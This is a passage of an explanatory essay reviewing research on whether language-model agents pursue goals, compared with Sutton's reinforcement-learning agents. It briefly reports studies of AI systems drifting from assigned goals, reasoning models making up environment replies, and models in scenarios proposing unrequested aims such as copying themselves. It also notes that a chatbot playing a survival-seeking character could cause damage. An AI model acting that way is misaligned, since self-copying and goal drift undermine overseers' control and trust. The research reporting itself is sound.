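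Andreas trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia to show how this could happen. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by one author but did not identify the kind of author. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. A simple classifier given the network's internal activity partway through an article could identify the kind of author 98 percent of the time. When Andreas started the network with the average activity from articles by the first kind of author, it wrote as that kind of author would 89 percent of the time.

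The network has no consistent beliefs from one article to the next, so Andreas concluded that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent. This fits the claim about goals. But the experiment counts against the claim about usefulness, because a developer who wants the network to write like one particular author only has to find the right starting state or prompt.

The invented authors listed facts and weren't trying to achieve anything, so for evidence about goals Andreas relied on a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the Internet is wrong. Language models answered about 38 percent of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. The share rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed the answers, so the models could evidently do better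 than they did with the ordinary prompt.

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied a similar idea to chatbots, which they described as playing roles. They used the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. When a chatbot answering the questions names an object at the end, the user can ask it to generate that reply again. It may then name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never settled on one at the start, as a person would.

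For many tasks, a system can imitate a goal-seeker well only by doing what a goal-seeker does. To imitate a strong chess player, it has to make strong moves, and if software carries out the bookings a language model makes, the traveller gets a real ticket. Shanahan and colleagues likewise argued that a chatbot that only plays a character fighting for survival could still do damage if it had the means.

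A model that pursues a given goal should behave differently from one that only imitates a writer with that goal when the goal calls for something the writer would probably not do. People often stop checking their work when a rough answer looks good enough, so an imitator might stop there too, even if the prompt asked for the best possible result. An imitator might also lose its goal in a long text that increasingly resembles something else. Neither failure would prove that a system is only imitating, because people with real goals also get lazy and distracted. But a system that rarely failed in these ways would be hard to distinguish from an agent with a given goal.

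### Separating effort from ability

A low score can mean that an agent wasn't able to do a task or that it didn't use the abilities it had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

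(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

All three scores are averages. An agent that acts at random gets 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, even if those abilities are poor.

The hard part is finding the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that they could split into smaller ones, set in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 percent of the block's height. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model about these errors and that repeated measurements help.

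The researchers first gave the model the smaller task of estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding a recorded error to each block's true height and choosing the two blocks that looked tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did before.

Suppose there are four blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and someone who knew all the heights would average 17. If the simulation predicts 16.8 centimetres from the model's measuring ability and its real towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. (The 16.8 and 16.2 are invented.)

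In another task, the model received the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height, which tested whether it would work through enough arrangements. In a third task, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced 20 percent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

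Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Both did about as well as their abilities allowed when they had to plan and build, though neither built perfectly. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference could have been chance. Most of the other models fell clearly short of their abilities on at least some tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

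Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 centimetres. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would proceed for now, and it built towers that were not the best possible. A single reading at these heights is typically off by about a centimetre, so the readings could easily have put the third and fourth blocks in the wrong order. The last reading must have been too high, because no block was taller than 10 centimetres. Averaging four readings of each block would have halved the typical error.

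The same model did better in one run of the two-block task. It measured four blocks once each, measured the two that looked tallest three more times each, and built the tallest possible tower. One of the repeated readings was low enough to have misled the model if it had been that block's only reading.

Long conversations might have made the models worse at everything, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so conversation length was not the main cause.

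Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring ability allowed. The models ranked fairly similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the measure partly captures a general trait.

#### Which goal was the model pursuing?

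A model that stops after one measurement may be pursuing a slightly different goal, such as building a good tower without taking too long. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. The researchers' measure covers only the goal in the prompt.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Researchers often illustrate it with a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. The same path through the maze fits all of these goals, so they conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a researcher's description fits the system.

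Behaviour in one situation rarely identifies a single goal. This is as true of Sutton's squirrel and a chess program as it is of a language model, so it gives no reason to treat language models differently. A researcher can narrow down the possible goals by changing the situation, for example by making measurements instant and telling the model so. If the model still took only one reading, a goal of saving time would no longer explain its behaviour well.

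*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) predicted which questions 12 models would get right on six ordinary benchmarks. Adding measures of the models' tendencies to measures of their abilities improved the predictions slightly on unfamiliar kinds of data, but made no detectable difference on familiar ones.

Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before acting, because these models often made up the environment's replies. The study's scores therefore describe models from early 2025 and earlier, and are weak evidence about the systems that companies sold as agents in 2026.

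### Trying things out

An agent that doesn't know which action is best has to try some that may turn out badly. Researchers often test how an agent handles this with a row of buttons, each of which gives a reward with a different, unknown probability. The agent has a limited number of presses and sees only the result of the button it presses. If it settles on a button too early, it may never find the best one, but if it keeps trying them all, it wastes presses on bad ones.

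A standard solution, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives each button the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The algorithm then presses the button with the highest score. Suppose one button has paid out 18 times in 30 presses and another has paid out once in 3. Their scores are 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 and 0.33 + 1.53 = 1.86, so UCB presses the second button, which has a worse record but might still be the better one. It also tries every button at least once.

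Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. In the main task, the best of five buttons gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. In more than 60 percent of 500-press runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and then abandoned it. With some other prompts, it made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

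Only one of the many set-ups worked. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that suggested exploring, asked for written reasoning and listed the average result for each button. In runs of 200 presses, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of 3 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent when it was given the raw history instead of the averages. The difference is about one run out of 40 compared with five out of 40, so it is weak evidence on its own. A harness can easily keep such averages for five buttons, but doing so is much harder when an agent is exploring a company's software.

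#### Knowing what to do and doing it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why language models explore badly. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the larger two tried six or seven. Most of this exploration happened in the first ten presses, after which the models mostly stayed with the best button they had found.

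The largest model did this even when it had worked out what to do. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time. When they did, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. Gemini 1.5 Pro had similarly noted that it ought to measure again. Both models could state the better method, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain what they did.

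The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever its history contained most often. Schmied and colleagues gave it histories in which someone had chosen buttons at random and then pressed one many times. It picked the repeated button 96 percent of the time regardless of the reward, compared with 14 percent for the largest model. This is a natural mistake for a text predictor, because in most records of human behaviour, people repeat an action for a reason. It is closely related to the error Ortega and colleagues described, in which an imitator treats its own past choices as evidence about what an expert would do.

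Reinforcement learning reduced these problems but did not remove them. The smallest model went from trying about 40 percent of the buttons to trying 50 percent, or 70 percent when the training also rewarded it for pressing a new button. A simpler remedy worked even better for the largest model, which did almost as well as UCB when the researchers had it try every button once at the start. It could therefore use information well but was poor at gathering it.

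Training the smallest model to imitate recordings of UCB also brought it close to UCB's performance. Imitation was enough because UCB bases its choices only on results that appear in the recordings, so the model had all the information UCB used. Sutton's argument that agents must learn from experience is therefore too strong for this skill, though someone first had to invent a good method to imitate.

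#### Repeats on newer models

Most of these models are old, and later tests have had mixed results. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model two options. When one was clearly better, the models chose it at least 95 percent of the time at the least random settings, and they rarely checked the other. This is efficient if the first impression is right and nothing changes. When the two options were equally good, the models still tended to favour the one they had started with.

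A model that writes about exploring doesn't necessarily explore more. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their chains of thought. But how strongly they expressed an intention to explore had no detectable correlation with how rare or novel their choices were, and only a weak one with how much new ground they covered. All three correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

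*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) included GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model had to find a good option using noisy measurements, and it used 44 percent of them on options it had already tested. The study attributes most of the model's shortfall to what it chose to explore and much less to its final pick. Models re-measured too little in the block task, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol lost more here by leaving options untested, so the problem seems to be dividing measurements between new options and ones already tested. But GPT-6.1 Sol was running at its lowest reasoning setting, and its prompt didn't mention measurement errors, so the result doesn't show how well it explores with more reasoning and a prompt that mentions the noise.

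Developers can also supply an exploration strategy that the model lacks. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites work by Arumugam and Griffiths, who had a language model carry out the steps of a classical exploration algorithm. This worked much better than relying on a prompt to produce exploration. Games with unexplained rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, also require exploration, but their scores depend on many other skills too.

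### Distractions, drift and intermediate aims

An agent that works for hours reads far more text about its own actions than about its goal, which may be stated in a single sentence at the start. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether language-model agents keep to their goals in these conditions. They gave the agents a goal in a simulated trading company, then pressured them to pursue a competing one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the test. All the models drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as the text grew longer and they became more likely to repeat its patterns.

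We would expect this if a prompt only selects a character, because later text can gradually suggest a different one. But people also slip into habits at work, so the result doesn't prove that explanation. The tested agents are also much older than those of 2026, and a harness can reduce the problem by repeating the goal at intervals.

Habits from training can also compete with the goal in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a fully visible grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

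The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up 17 percent of the time, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. On other grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It pursued the given goal well, but something like a typical player's habit of collecting keys led it to make detours.

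Fetching a key to open a locked door is an intermediate aim that serves a final goal. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help with many different goals, so safety researchers worry that a strongly goal-directed system might pursue them without being asked. Reinforcement learning could make this more likely because it rewards whatever leads to success.

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues compared how language models responded to written scenarios. They looked for aims the models had not been given, such as an AI copying itself when asked to make money. They reported more of these aims in models like OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, than in ordinary chat models. But the models came from different companies and differed in size and data, and the chat models had also gone through reinforcement learning, based on people's ratings. A model that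 writes about an AI copying itself may also be continuing a familiar kind of story. A stronger test would train copies of one base model, some with task rewards and some without, then put them in an environment where extra resources are available but take effort to get.

### Looking inside the networks

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model is working toward a goal or producing text that happens to lead there. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as where the goal is. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

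Arghal and colleagues used probes on GPT-OSS-20B as it moved around the grid. One probe recovered a blurred map that placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. If this map had been correct, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been the best move. Some agreement would occur by chance, because on an open grid two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal. The finding still illustrates a weakness of purely behavioural tests, in which an agent that misreads its surroundings can look as though it isn't pursuing its goal.

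A second probe predicted the model's upcoming moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model wrote its reasoning and 66.5 percent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, however, because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares.

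Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. The model's actions changed only when they did this in every layer at once, which is close to showing the model a different grid. It therefore remains uncertain whether the model uses the particular map and plan that they had found with probes.

#### Rhymes and warehouses

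In 2025, Anthropic researchers found clearer evidence of planning in how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Activations associated with the word "rabbit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they added activations for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The model had therefore picked a target several words ahead and chosen the earlier words to reach it.

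Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning of rhymes contradicts the idea that a model producing one token at a time can only look one token ahead. Training a model to predict text accurately encourages this kind of planning, because the middle of a rhyming line often depends on how the line will end. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had received further training after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show which stage produced the ability.

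Thomas Bush and colleagues reported a comparable result in 2025 for an agent that learned only from rewards. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planner or separate world model, but the researchers could use probes on its activations to predict which way it would later move and push boxes across particular squares. The agent seemed to extend possible routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it improved these routes when it had extra time before its first move. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent tended to follow it.

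In both the Sokoban agent and Claude, a representation of a later outcome controls what the network does now. The Sokoban agent builds and revises a route through a world where its moves have consequences, while Claude chooses a word and writes a line that leads up to it. Nobody has matched the two computations step by step yet, so the experiments don't show that the two systems plan in the same way. They do show that planning can arise in a network without a built-in planner, whether the network learns mainly from text or entirely from rewards.

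#### Prediction errors without temporal difference training

A third finding comes closer to a shared mechanism. In 2024, Can Demircan and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning tasks as text, including navigating a small grid. The model improved as it saw more results, although its weights stayed fixed. The researchers separated its activations into simpler features and found some that closely followed the temporal difference error, the signal Sutton's agents learn from after each step. Disabling these features made the model's choices worse and disturbed its later estimates of how good each action was, as expected if it was using them to learn.

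Next-token training never calculates this error, so the network must have learned to compute it because it helps predict some kinds of text. The error is the same quantity in Llama and in a reinforcement learning agent, and it helps both correct their estimates of value. But the agent uses it to change its weights, whereas Llama uses it only to change how it processes the rest of the text. The tasks were small, and it is unclear how often the model does anything similar in ordinary conversation.

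In these tasks, an unexpected reward changed something in the model, and that change affected what the model did next. This partly answers Sutton's complaint that nothing in a language model changes when something unexpected happens. The complaint still holds over periods longer than the context window, because the model goes back to its earlier predictions once the record of the event drops out of the text.

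## Experiments with systems that set their own goals

In almost all the experiments so far, a person chose the goal by writing a prompt or a reward. Sutton wants an agent that also sets problems for itself. "Forming a goal" can mean at least three things. An agent chooses subgoals when it splits a given task into steps, such as checking a traveller's passport before booking a flight. It chooses practice goals when it picks what to work on next to become more capable, like a child who decides to learn to whistle. And it has ends of its own if it pursues something for its own sake that no person, prompt or reward specified.

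Choosing subgoals no longer separates the two fields. Language-model agents constantly choose subgoals, and reinforcement learning has a long history of methods for doing so. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes early methods, such as MAXQ, that required a programmer to specify the hierarchy of subtasks. Later methods learn part of that hierarchy. In Hafner's Director, for example, one policy picks subgoals and another learns to reach them from images. Practice goals and final goals are harder to assess.

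### Practice goals in reinforcement learning

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed agents that generate and pursue their own goals. They call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair

g = (z, R)

where z is a compact representation of the goal and R is a function that measures progress toward it. If a robot's goal is to have a cup on the shelf, z could be a sentence, a photograph or a set of coordinates, and R could return 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. When engineers train an agent on many goals in the ordinary way, they supply every z and R themselves. An autotelic agent has to produce its own goals, choose one, attempt it and score the attempt, then use the score to improve its policy. It ends up with a collection of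 skills that it can use later.

A simpler method is to give an agent no goal and reward it for novelty or surprise. This helps when other rewards are rare, but it can fail badly. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what it sees may stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next frame.

An agent that seeks learning progress avoids this trap. Suppose its success rate over the last thousand attempts has risen from 20 to 60 percent on one goal, stayed at 98 percent on another and stayed at zero on a third. Its progress is 40 percentage points on the first goal and zero on the other two, so it practises the first. Static offers no progress either, because the agent never gets better at predicting it.

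Colas and colleagues remark that one can often make an ordinary multi-goal agent autotelic by moving the process that generates goals inside the agent. This is a useful engineering step, but it also shows how little "autotelic" can mean, since the same programmer-written goal generator could sit in a training script or in the agent's own code.

### How OaK would work

Sutton's OaK ("options and knowledge") design is a plan for an agent that keeps inventing practice goals as it runs. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists five steps in its announcement of a talk by Sutton. A household robot can illustrate them.

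1. The agent creates a feature, a number it calculates from what it senses. One feature might be high whenever the room is bright.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature high.
3. It learns to solve the subproblem. The solution is an option, which consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. Here, the robot goes to the switch, presses it and stops once the room is bright.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be when it stops and how much reward it will collect on the way.
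5. It plans with these models.

The agent can then build new features from the old ones and repeat the steps. According to the blogger galtay's summary of Sutton's 2025 talk on the design, the agent does all of this in parallel, while also ranking its features and recording how useful each part has been.

Planning with options takes much less computation. If a robot has four possible movements and needs 20 of them to reach the kitchen, there are about a trillion sequences to consider. If it has ten options, and one takes it to the hall and another from the hall to the kitchen, there are only a hundred pairs. (These numbers are invented.)

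Most possible subproblems would waste the agent's time. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that in each subproblem the agent should maximise

(reward collected before stopping) + b · (value of the feature on stopping)

where b is the size of the bonus. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 3 for reaching the hall. Wading through a puddle costs 5 and going around it costs 1, so the two routes score −2 and 2, and the robot learns to go around. If the puddle were the only way, it would learn to stay where it is, which scores zero. A subproblem that ignored the main reward would teach it to wade. In tests on small grids, options of this kind seemed better suited to planning than the alternatives.

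The formula also shows that OaK's subproblems are practice goals that later serve as subgoals, and that the main reward limits what the agent will do to achieve them. In his Shanghai talk, as 胡 reports, Sutton said the power to define subproblems should pass entirely to the agent. He has not said the same about the reward. His "reward hypothesis", which galtay quotes, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes is the maximisation of a reward signal that the agent receives. An OaK agent would therefore invent many subproblems for itself while pursuing a main goal that someone else supplied.

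#### What exists so far

Sutton said in July 2026 that OaK could not yet be built in full. He had explained why in a lecture at MIT in May, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). OaK needs reliable continual learning, but conventional deep networks either forget what they knew or gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. He called this "the principal reason why I can't show you large scale examples". His abstract for *The Oak Architecture*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, includes one of his proposed remedies, which is to give every weight its own step size and have the agent learn these step sizes too. A step size controls how far a weight moves in each update.

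In the same lecture he showed a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next, and imagined the baby wondering what it could do with a piece of string and whether it could make a sound happen again. He argued that no designer could build in all such problems ahead of time. This seems right about babies, but it is weaker evidence about the best way to build a machine, because the same baby will soon spend years copying adults and listening to them.

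Other researchers have tested parts of a design like this. One difficulty is deciding what a subgoal should include. An agent that picks up a key for the first time might store the whole scene as its goal, including its own position and the colour of the wall, and then fail to recognise success in any other room. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) finds that most existing methods have this fault. Its agent looks for a sudden rise in novelty and keeps only the few features that account for it, so the subgoal becomes "have the key".

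*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) presents AgentOWL, an agent that learns skills together with a model of their effects. When AgentOWL practised only the goal of touching a key in a video game, it also improved at the intermediate skills leading to that goal, but not at unrelated ones. After learning one skill that took it back to the start of the game, it could combine old skills to reach other goals without more training. These results are roughly what OaK's third, fourth and fifth steps should make possible, though in a much simpler world than the one Sutton has in mind.

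### A language model that proposes the next task

In *Voyager*, a group led from Nvidia had GPT-4 choose what to do next in Minecraft (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The prompt gave it the overall goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible", along with the agent's inventory, its surroundings and lists of the tasks it had completed and failed. GPT-4 then proposed a task, such as making a stone shovel.

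GPT-4 also wrote a program to carry out the task. The harness ran the program and returned any error messages, and GPT-4 revised it. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the agent saved the program in a library for reuse. After four failed rounds of revision, the agent moved on to another task. The agent read the state of the game as text and used ready-made commands, so its results are not comparable with those of agents that play from the screen.

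Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents the team adapted for the game. It made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the system.

| Change | Effect on items found |
|---|---|
| Tasks in random order instead of GPT-4's proposals | 93% fewer |
| No check by GPT-4 that a task is complete | 73% fewer |
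| GPT-3.5 writes the programs instead of GPT-4 | About one-sixth as many |

A hand-designed curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's proposals, perhaps because it couldn't adapt to the agent's location. For example, an agent in a desert should start with sand and cactus.

This is good evidence against the claim about usefulness, at least for choosing practice goals. But choosing tasks at random is a weak baseline, because many Minecraft tasks are impossible until the player has made certain tools. The experiment didn't include a method that picks tasks by learning progress, which would also have avoided the impossible ones.

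Voyager also learns during use in a limited way. GPT-4's weights never change, but the library grows, and the programs in it are useful to other agents. AutoGPT, another agent, solved none of four new tasks in a fresh world by itself, but with Voyager's library it solved three of them at least once in three attempts. Sutton would say that knowledge belongs in the weights, and a library of programs can't store everything that practice teaches, such as how to move smoothly. But adding a new skill to the library doesn't overwrite an old one.

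### Estimating one's own progress

GPT-4 used general knowledge and a list of past results to guess which task was the right difficulty. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent to estimate which task was the right difficulty from its own record. The agent, a small model with 248 million weights, learned by reinforcement learning in a text world called Little-Zoo. Its goals ranged from picking up an object to growing a lion, which requires growing a plant with water, feeding the plant to a herbivore and feeding the herbivore to the lion.

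The experiment used 25,000 goals, each an instruction paired with a set of available objects. Four-fifths were impossible because a required object was missing, and 0.1 percent involved growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals at random for 500,000 attempts would try to grow a carnivore only about 500 times.

A second copy of the language model reads a goal and predicts C(g), the probability that the agent will achieve it. The system also keeps older versions of this predictor and calculates

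progress on goal g = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The agent then practises goals in proportion to its progress on them, with some random choices mixed in. Because it uses the absolute value of progress, it also returns to goals it has started to forget. The predictor works from the text of the goal, so success at growing one animal also changes its estimates for similar animals, including ones the agent has never tried to grow.

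MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90 percent success in every category without help from experts. Another method learned faster than MAGELLAN, but it used goal categories defined by experts, who had put all the impossible goals in a separate group. On new goals, MAGELLAN's estimates of its success rate were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the method with expert categories and 0.53 for one that tracked each goal separately.

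Pretraining on text may not explain how the predictor identified similar goals. Before training in Little-Zoo, the model's representations of the goals showed no clear grouping by category, and keeping the language model frozen gave poor results. All the methods in the comparison used the same language model, so the experiment shows the value of estimating progress but doesn't measure the value of starting from text.

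Gaven and colleagues wrote the list of goals and the program that checks for success. Later in 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero, a system that has no such list. A language model writes short programming problems for itself and then tries to solve them, and a computer runs the programs to find the right answers. The model gets one reward for solving a problem and another for posing it. The reward for posing a problem is 1 minus the model's success rate on it, or zero if the model always fails, so a problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This keeps the problems close to the limit of what the model can solve, where they are also most useful for training with group-relative methods like GRPO.

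Dividing goal-setting into three jobs shows how much each system does for itself.

| System | Overall aim | Source of the next goal | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN | Success on all goals in the list, set by researchers | Agent picks from the researchers' list | Researchers' program |
| Voyager | Discovering diverse things, set in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Absolute Zero | Rewards for posing and solving problems, set by researchers | Language model | A computer running the code |
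| OaK (a design) | Main reward, set by a designer | Agent, from its own features | Agent, from the feature and the reward |

Of the four systems, Voyager and OaK leave the most to the agent, though Voyager relies on a language model and OaK avoids using one. A person supplies the overall aim in all four.

### Do the goals come from human text?

Voyager's proposals almost certainly drew on what people had written about Minecraft. GPT-4 had learned that players make a wooden pickaxe before a stone one, and its mistaken proposals also seem to come from people's writing about games. It sometimes asked the agent to make a copper sword, which did not exist in Minecraft at the time but is common in other games and in player-made modifications of Minecraft. GPT-4 also made mistakes when judging results, and once failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

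Although these proposals have a human source, they are just as useful. Most people's goals also come from others, as Patel's example of Arctic hunters suggests, and a child's plan to learn the violin is no worse because she got the idea from a cousin. Some autotelic agents also learn from people. In IMAGINE, a system that Cédric Colas and others described in 2020, a simulated partner tells the agent in simple sentences what it has just done. The agent recombines the words into goals it has never heard, such as growing something it has so far only picked up.

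Human text limits which goals a language model is likely to propose. The model will rarely suggest an experiment that has no name in any language, whereas an OaK agent could set itself a subproblem from any pattern in its sensations. But nearly all such patterns are worthless, and in his lecture Sutton listed creating good new features among the problems he has yet to solve. Human text provides a ready-made filter, which helps with choosing goals in the same way that a pretrained policy helps with choosing actions. It also has the same weakness, because a goal that the model would almost never propose gets almost no practice.

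How much the filter helps should therefore depend on how familiar the world is. One could test this by changing Minecraft's recipes so that what people have written about the game is misleading, then comparing GPT-4's proposals with goals chosen by learning progress. If GPT-4 adapted after a few failures, its proposals would depend on more than recall. (The games in ARC-AGI-3, which don't state their aim, test something else, namely whether an agent can find a goal that a designer has hidden.)

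### Language-model agents without a task

If language models had goals of their own, those goals might show when nobody gives them a task. In 2025, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a harness that kept prompting them to continue and let them store memories, but gave them no task. Over 18 runs, he saw three patterns. Some agents started projects and worked on them over many cycles, some investigated their own thinking, and some wrote about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run.

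Anthropic had reported something similar earlier that year. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a set topic, most conversations drifted toward consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes. The company said it had not trained the model to do this.

Several things could explain this regularity, which is greater than one might expect from a model that merely continued whatever text it was given. The texts it was given were nearly the same each time. A harness that repeatedly prompts a model forces it to write something, and much fiction describes what an artificial mind does when its makers leave it alone. Developers also train chat models to be thoughtful and to talk about themselves in certain ways.

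Behaviour like this would be better evidence of a goal if the agent kept to its project despite interference. To test this, someone could let an agent start a project, then delete part of the work, offer it an easier project or reword the harness's instructions. If the agent kept returning to the same project, its behaviour would be hard to describe without mentioning a goal. The studies measured what agents drift into, which is closer to GPT-OSS-20B's habit of collecting useless keys.

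### Do large models have consistent preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and other institutions took a more direct approach in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs of outcomes and asked the models which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a sum of money to the deaths of a number of people. The researchers asked about each pair many times, in both orders, and then looked for a single scale that could explain all the answers.

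Their model gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the probability of preferring outcome A to outcome B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A has an average value of 1.0, B has 0.4, C has −0.2, and every variance is 0.5. The language model should then prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, B to C 73 percent of the time and A to C 88 percent of the time. Random or contradictory answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, would not fit any such scale.

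Larger models fitted much better than smaller ones and contradicted themselves less often. They also valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible results, as the theory of rational choice requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. No developer would want some of these values. For example, GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country.

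Critics object that the answers depend on how the questions are asked. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that the preferences models express in surveys and forced choices are highly unstable when the format changes. A forced choice can also create the appearance of a preference. Someone forced to choose between two strangers' lives will give an answer that is weak evidence of what they value. Presenting the options in both orders doesn't fully solve the problem. A model that always picks the first option will split its answers evenly, so it will be scored as indifferent.

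Mazeika and colleagues had varied the wording and the language themselves and found largely similar results, so not all of this is noise. The two findings may be compatible. A model can have a fairly stable overall ranking, in which peace is better than war, and still give unstable answers to fine comparisons between countries, which attracted the attention.

Even a perfectly stable ranking of outcomes would not be a goal, just as a thermometer can rank rooms by temperature without trying to warm any of them. To connect the preferences to goals, researchers would have to give a model money, tools and a free choice, and check whether it spends effort on the outcomes it ranks highly. The answers also come mostly from chat models, so they neither support nor weaken the claim about goals, which concerns models that have only been pretrained.

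### What philosophers require of an agent

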